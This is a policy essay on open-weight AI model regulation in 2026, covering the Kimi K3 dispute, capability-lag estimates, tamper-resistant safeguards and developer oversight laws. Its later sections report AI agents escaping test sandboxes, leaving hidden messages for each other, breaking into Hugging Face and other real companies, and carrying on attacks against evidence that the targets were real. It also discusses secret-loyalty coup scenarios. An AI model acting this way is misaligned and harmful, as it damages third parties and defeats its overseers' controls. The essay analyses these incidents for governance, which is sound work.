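In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged the models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict access only if the risks grew.

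This approach takes the uplift premise seriously, but if officials wait until a published model has proved dangerous, they will be too late to stop it spreading. Monitoring can work only if they study closed models, which usually reach a given ability first, and decide what to do before an open model catches up.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported openness more strongly. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It also argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American.

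### The dispute over Kimi K3

By 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and the bad actor in Washington's argument changed as a result. In 2024 officials had worried mainly about people who might download an American model, but by 2026 they worried about the Chinese companies that published their own. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

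On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Lawfare also describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

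Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were early signatories. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, abstained at first but signed over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

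Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called the company the only leading developer to refuse, and David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good".

Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open models undercut. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Nvidia gains whenever more companies run their own models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments against other evidence.

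### Who a ban would stop

Amodei worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may make this more likely. But his first argument against forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models is that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would therefore not reduce the danger, because a bank would obey it while a criminal would download a copy from a foreign website.

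Such a ban would do badly when judged by Anderljung and Hazell's two ratios. If it ended half of all legitimate use and 2% of misuse, to take invented numbers, its targetedness ratio would be 0.04. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the total harm from misuse were more than 25 times the total benefit of legitimate use.

He worries more that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little effect on that danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

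Khawam (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since developers need them to train a model before they can publish it. The November rule on remote computing applies at this chokepoint, and it will delay the next Chinese models if the forecasts by people close to Moonshot and Z.AI are right. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman praised the rule for "keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". The rule will also give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI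 and Moonshot AI* (2026) observes.

Restricting American open models would deny attackers even less, because they could use Chinese ones. The essay in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model themselves. If American companies stopped releasing open models, these users would build on Chinese ones, and China's progress would probably not slow.

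### Whether openness helps defenders

The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It also argues that many outside researchers will find and fix problems in a model they can examine, as programmers have done with open-source software.

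The June shutdown supports part of this, because security teams lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by government order, and nobody could have taken an open model from them. The letter also addresses the keeper premise, arguing that a few closed models are single points of failure, which can suffer break-ins or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because programmers can fix faulty code and release a new version, but researchers who find a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove it from copies other people hold.

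Amodei agrees that openness widens access and strengthens competition, but doubts that it necessarily favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into production. Software makers can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so the letter's argument about defenders is strongest for hacking. Neither side has shown that the same answer holds for every field.

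Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Current Chinese models offer little support for that claim. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind on safety.

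### What a restriction on closed models buys

UK AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a smaller set of long simulated attacks on company networks. It then found the closed model that performed about as well as an open-weight one and counted the months between their releases.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
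|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Network attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

Overall, the institute estimates that the best open model trails by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The network attacks are weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and nobody defends the simulated networks. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

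That lag limits how much harm a restriction on a closed model can prevent. In the invented example at the start of this reference, a restriction that stopped 40% of attackers prevented $60 million of harm. If that harm would have been spread evenly over a year, the restriction would prevent $50 million when an open-weight equivalent appears after ten months, the lag in 2025, $35 million when it appears after seven, and $20 million when it appears after four.

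A restriction on a closed model can cost more than the harm it prevents if it still binds legitimate users after attackers have an equivalent. If attackers get one after four months, a year-long restriction would cost legitimate users $30 million and prevent only $20 million of harm. Such restrictions should therefore expire on a set date or when an equivalent becomes available.

If the lag holds for Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November. But UK AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

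Tests of Kimi K3, which the British institute ran with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before the weights were released, gave mixed evidence. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, above GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models managed it in 20 on average. Yet it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten tries, and only four public closed models had completed that attack before. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, TechInformed reports.

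These comparisons may understate how useful open models are to attackers. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. Someone who wants an exploit may already get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses.

Defenders can use the lag to find and fix flaws if they have access to the better model. The June order cut off access to Fable 5 for 18 days, between a twelfth and a seventh of a lag of four to seven months. Limited release might also lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot reach. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences against distillation cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models. The next estimate of the lag may show whether Chinese developers had depended on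 that reasoning.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

If developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove, the choice between open and closed release would matter less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, reported protection that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Qi and colleagues (2024) then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to such tests could make the protection fail, and warned that a safeguard's durability is easy to overestimate.

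Filtering the training data has worked better than earlier methods of protecting models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. They lost no measurable ability on unrelated tasks, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

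Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model may learn more from the few harmful documents a filter misses. Beam, the open-weight model that the American company Reflection released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

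Modular training is a way to deal with imperfect filters. Developers train the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in one part of the network, and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested a version on a small model trained on Wikipedia, using general biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When some documents were mislabeled, the method removed the subject with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a common method that removes knowledge after training.

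Amodei cited newer research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a reason not to decide in advance that open models are unsafe. In principle, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted biologists and publish the reduced one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for new standards and better preparation by society alongside such safeguards. This seems wise, because even if careful developers adopt safeguards, an attacker can choose the open model with the weakest protection.

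### Testing without exemptions

Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position but relies less on the threat of bad actors. It calls bans on open models a terrible idea, but argues that the developers of these models should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels, because even ordinary use of AI models causes foreseeable harm.

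A test of an open model has to account for how users could modify it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than o3, a closed model the company already sold. The uplift premise, that release would make bad actors more capable, therefore failed for most purposes, which supported publication.

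If an open-weight model failed a test, its developer could only remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private, whereas the seller of a closed model could also add monitoring or limit its customers. Mandatory testing would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of some models, though the ban would rest on evidence about the particular model. The requirement would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek unless the Chinese government took part. Amodei acknowledges this, and thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because it would serve China's interests too.

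### Washington, Brussels and Beijing since July

The White House took a different course from the one Amodei wanted. On 4 August it showed technology companies its framework for reviewing powerful models, which President Trump had called for in a June order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be submitted to the government before release, and submission would be voluntary. Open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

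The exemption makes some sense if open models always trail closed ones, because the government will already have examined models of similar ability. But officials will have judged those models with safeguards and monitoring in place. The framework also calls for a check before the release of a closed model, which the company can later withdraw, but not before the release of open weights, which it can't.

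Washington has treated Chinese models more strictly, mainly through government purchasing. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated late July, to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes that the order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology. The department's reasons included servers in China and security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that they also included the risk that the technology could track users.

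Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and online service. An agency that runs the published weights on its own computers sends nothing to China. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour, so the wider order is defensible for sensitive work, but that is a separate danger that requires its own evidence. A purchasing rule is also much less burdensome than a general ban, since it limits only what the government and its suppliers use.

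Zhou describes two further proposals in Congress. A House bill of 1 October would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", and a section of the Senate's defence bill would cover ten Chinese developers and models derived from theirs. An earlier bill, reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

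In November a joint report by House committees compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, partly because no American open model matched their price and performance. Its first recommendation is to build an alternative. The comparison is imperfect because a customer can keep running a downloaded model without its maker, but a company that has built its products around one may still find it expensive to replace. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs (Dille, 2026).

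The European Union had settled its position before Kimi K3 appeared. Its AI Act spares developers of genuinely open models some paperwork, but the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must test them and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. This is close to what Amodei asked for, although the act does not require government approval before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop European companies from offering it but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

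Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry, which called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

China's own policy on open models is less settled than it looks. In Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing, which many took as an endorsement of open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi then turned to security and control, and ended the speech with a call to guard against losing control of AI. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security and control. Openness brings Chinese companies users and attention abroad, and undercuts American companies' prices. Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so it evidently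 considered the risks of Kimi K3 acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might. The government is also expanding its export controls. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that in October the Commerce Ministry said it would add 40 products, some of them in AI, to the list that exporters must register before selling abroad. If officials applied that requirement to model weights, they could review an open release before it happened.

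## Harm that starts with AI developers and who oversees them

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, which is a strong reason to leave the most capable models with the companies that built them, provided those companies can be trusted to keep them safely. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during the companies' own tests. No malicious user took part, and nobody had more access to the models than the developers did.

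### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

The largest incident happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. It gave many agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and from May onwards agents in training used that service to leave messages for each other and get online.

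In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted a set of hacking tests. Within days the agents had a new message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Looking for answers online, the agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and wide control over several groups of servers. They also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

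Most of the agents had already found the answer the test required. Many carried on because they had read the test's public grading code, which was stricter than the version OpenAI used. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores. A few wrote that the attack was unethical and withdrew.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models and its own precautions. Training had reinforced some elaborate forms of cheating, and the company had run these tests without the monitoring and other safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The public therefore had a safer version of the technology than OpenAI's own researchers. Staff had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders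 who handled the July crash did not know how much the agents were communicating.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. One of Irregular's fictional companies shared its name with a real one, and a model took credentials from the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The two victims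 that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had found a fourth case, from January, and changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, making it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. They also admitted that they should not have inferred what a model believed from what it wrote. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

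Meta announced a similar break-in on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service, and cited a report that the model had altered that company's systems. Meta refused to give further details, according to NPR (2026).

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the others it found login details left in a public repository. Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents only once the *Wall Street Journal* had the story. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that Google found no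 damage and did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, since the model had stopped when it discovered that the companies were real.

A model stopping once is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may have stopped by luck. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats.

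Better test environments would have prevented the cases that Irregular's error made possible, but not all of the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. On 20 September another OpenAI model got round the limits on a training task, which was meant to use a stored copy of the web, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the company's written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a "kill switch" also failed. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Campbell's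 *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training.

These cases count against the keeper premise, although the known damage was small compared with the fraud and hacking that criminals deliberately commit with AI. They don't show that everyone should have the models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, came close to that view in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), arguing that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open models, so this view suits its business. Someone who runs a comparable open model at home could make the same mistakes as OpenAI with nobody monitoring the agents. But restricting customers' access could not have prevented any of these break-ins,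 because the companies were using their own models.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Most safety testing is designed for models that a company is about to sell, but a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

METR tried to assess this risk directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's researchers examine the most capable models the companies had in use at the time, including the models' written reasoning. METR assessed how each company was using its agents instead of waiting for the next release. That approach is better suited to misalignment because an agent with access to a company's code and servers can do harm before any customer uses it.

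Models that do AI research pose a related danger, since an undetected fault in them could affect the systems they help build. In February Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models' automated research to be very low. METR (2026), in the original version of its review, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but Anthropic was judging its own models, and few people outside the company could have checked it.

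Competition puts any one developer at a disadvantage if it acts cautiously. After the July incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, moved staff to security work, and acknowledged significant costs and delays. A rival that had not yet had an incident could use those weeks to catch up. OpenAI did slow down, so a developer can resist this pressure, but it did so after agents had broken into another company.

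### Concentration of power

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought that competition between developers would become much less dangerous if companies and governments took practical precautions. They were less hopeful about the centralisation of power. Even with those precautions, they put the chance that centralisation causes a catastrophe within five years above 10%, as they did for only four of the other 23 risks.

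In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might not need them, even in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen in three ways:

- A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
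- The people who build an AI system give it a secret loyalty, which passes security checks and takes effect after the army has adopted it.
- A few insiders have exclusive use of AI that far exceeds human ability in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

Access restrictions could make exclusive use more likely, because they let fewer people use the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers share those systems with several independent groups, check them for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse by their own staff. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. None of this requires a developer to publish a model's weights, so their argument against control by one group still allows some restrictions on access.

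The argument assumes that AI systems become far more capable than people, and that armies and ministries hand them a great deal of work without checking them well. Several companies also have models of similar strength, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain exclusive control. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that AI systems might refuse an illegal order, as some soldiers would. But developers influence what their models refuse, and a leader who wanted obedience could have those refusals trained away.

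### Laws and promises that reach developers

The main rules for developers differ on whether they cover models used only inside a company and whether they cover unintended harm.

| Rule | Force | Use inside the company | Harm without malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Covered | Covered, if catastrophic |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to apply from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
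| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Law, enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary | Disputed for research and testing | Covered, including loss of control |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the same standards |
| US consumer protection law | Existing law | Only if consumers are misled or unfairly harmed | Covered, since intent is not required |

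SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model evades its developer's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

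SB 53 covers the right subject, but it would probably not have required reports on most of the 2026 break-ins. Nobody was killed or injured. The law also counts it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to hide what it did. OpenAI's agents came closer by hiding messages in folder names, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception.

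New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Both laws leave much of the judgement to the company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU code, but it also has an older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Under the older policy, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. When a company publishes its framework, outsiders can at least compare what it promised with what it did.

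The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control as a risk alongside weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can now examine models itself, order recalls and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

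The break-ins may be the first test of these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think this covers the companies' tests. The exemption fits OpenAI's internal research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to partners before some of its agents copied private data from Hugging Face in July.

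The United States has no comparable federal law. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. The administration instead chose voluntary commitments, and on 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

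The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to answer questions without a new statute. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive conduct even if nobody meant to deceive, so a company that exaggerated how well it controlled its models could be liable. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself and said nothing about it would be harder for the commission to act against under this authority.

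### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators could see what these laws miss, if companies gave them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions. This is a sensible approach, but its value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say.

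*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

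OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) stated at the top of that report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it.

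These arrangements cover internal use and misalignment more directly than any of the laws do, but a company can end them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. SE Gyges also points out that METR works from a research centre that hosts some AI companies' employees, which METR discloses.

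METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report suggests that METR can reach unwelcome conclusions despite these ties. A more basic problem is that it can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. Outside evaluators can also cause harm. Models from three companies reached their victims through the misconfigured environments of Irregular, an independent tester.

### Amodei's November proposals

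Amodei wants the law to require much of what companies now do voluntarily. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading company. It would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

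Earlier proposals for tests before release deal mainly with what customers might do with a model, while the new proposals for a waiting period and a power over training apply to models that no customer has seen. These would have been relevant to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can say whether an assessment in May would have found the problem. Anthropic's own testing before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave as it did.

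David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large company can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and a rule that delays everyone may preserve the leader's advantage. Other chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had backed Amodei's earlier call to slow down in September. Their support could mean that even competitors clearly see the danger, or that the leading companies share an interest in keeping others out.

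The charge has some force, but Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rules are good. Anthropic's own models broke into real companies, and the plan would let the government stop anyone's training, including Anthropic's. Whether the companies capture the rules would depend on who writes the tests, how large a company must be before the rules apply, and whether officials can act without the companies' agreement. The White House accord deserves suspicion by the same standard, because it relies on companies' voluntary promises and on auditors they hire.

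Foreign competition is a better objection. The British institute estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones at hacking by four to seven months. If a wait of two to three months delayed every American developer by that long but did not delay their foreign rivals, it would use up about 30% to 75% of that lead. Supporters could answer that a lead has little value if the developer cannot control the model, and that Chinese developers partly depend on distilling American models.

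### Blaming the model or the company

The laws and frameworks described here mostly define the danger as something a model might do, such as deceiving its developer or escaping control. The computer scientist Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that this hides the people who made the model. A model's judgement comes from those who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set the limits for its tests. Singhal borrows the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator is blamed for a machine they could hardly control. He thinks that with AI, the machine is blamed and the people behind it escape blame.

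California's definition of a critical safety incident illustrates Singhal's point. It includes a model deceiving its developer, but the only person it takes into account is an evaluator who set out to provoke the deception. It doesn't mention whoever deployed the model, connected it to other systems or gave it the task. Singhal also objects that developers choose which risks to measure and decide when their own precautions are good enough. He says they offer security, which means keeping a model within limits its owner sets, but call it safety, which would mean that society finds the remaining risk acceptable.

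The 2026 incidents support him only in part. Anthropic first blamed the test environment and later the model, as he would predict. But it had experimental evidence for the change, and if a model attacks a company it knows to be real, sealing the test properly would only conceal the model's fault. OpenAI wrote that its agents took actions "no human directed", but it also described the monitoring it had left off and the early signs its staff had not passed on, so blaming the model need not hide human decisions if someone reports both.

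Singhal would require incident reports to say who decided what. He would also require companies that keep their methods secret to prove that their models did not cause a reported harm, unless they register their training practices with a public authority. The reporting rule seems right and would cost little. The burden of proof is harder to defend, because some harms have many causes and even a careful company could not disprove its part in them. Fear of liability might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and two of the victims had not noticed them.

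Calling the developers bad actors would repeat much of the mistake he describes, by suggesting that one company's character caused the harm and that a better company would have prevented it. But Irregular's error affected Anthropic, Meta and Google, so replacing any one of them would have left the same faulty tests running at the others. The AI Security Institute is a government body with nothing to sell, and Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in its hands too. In Stone's scheme these are cases of carelessness, which governments usually answer with inspection, training and liability. Those remedies still let people hold a company responsible for particular decisions, such as OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May. The bad-actor label, which American officials applied to Anthropic in June, gives a company another reason not to disclose its next failure.
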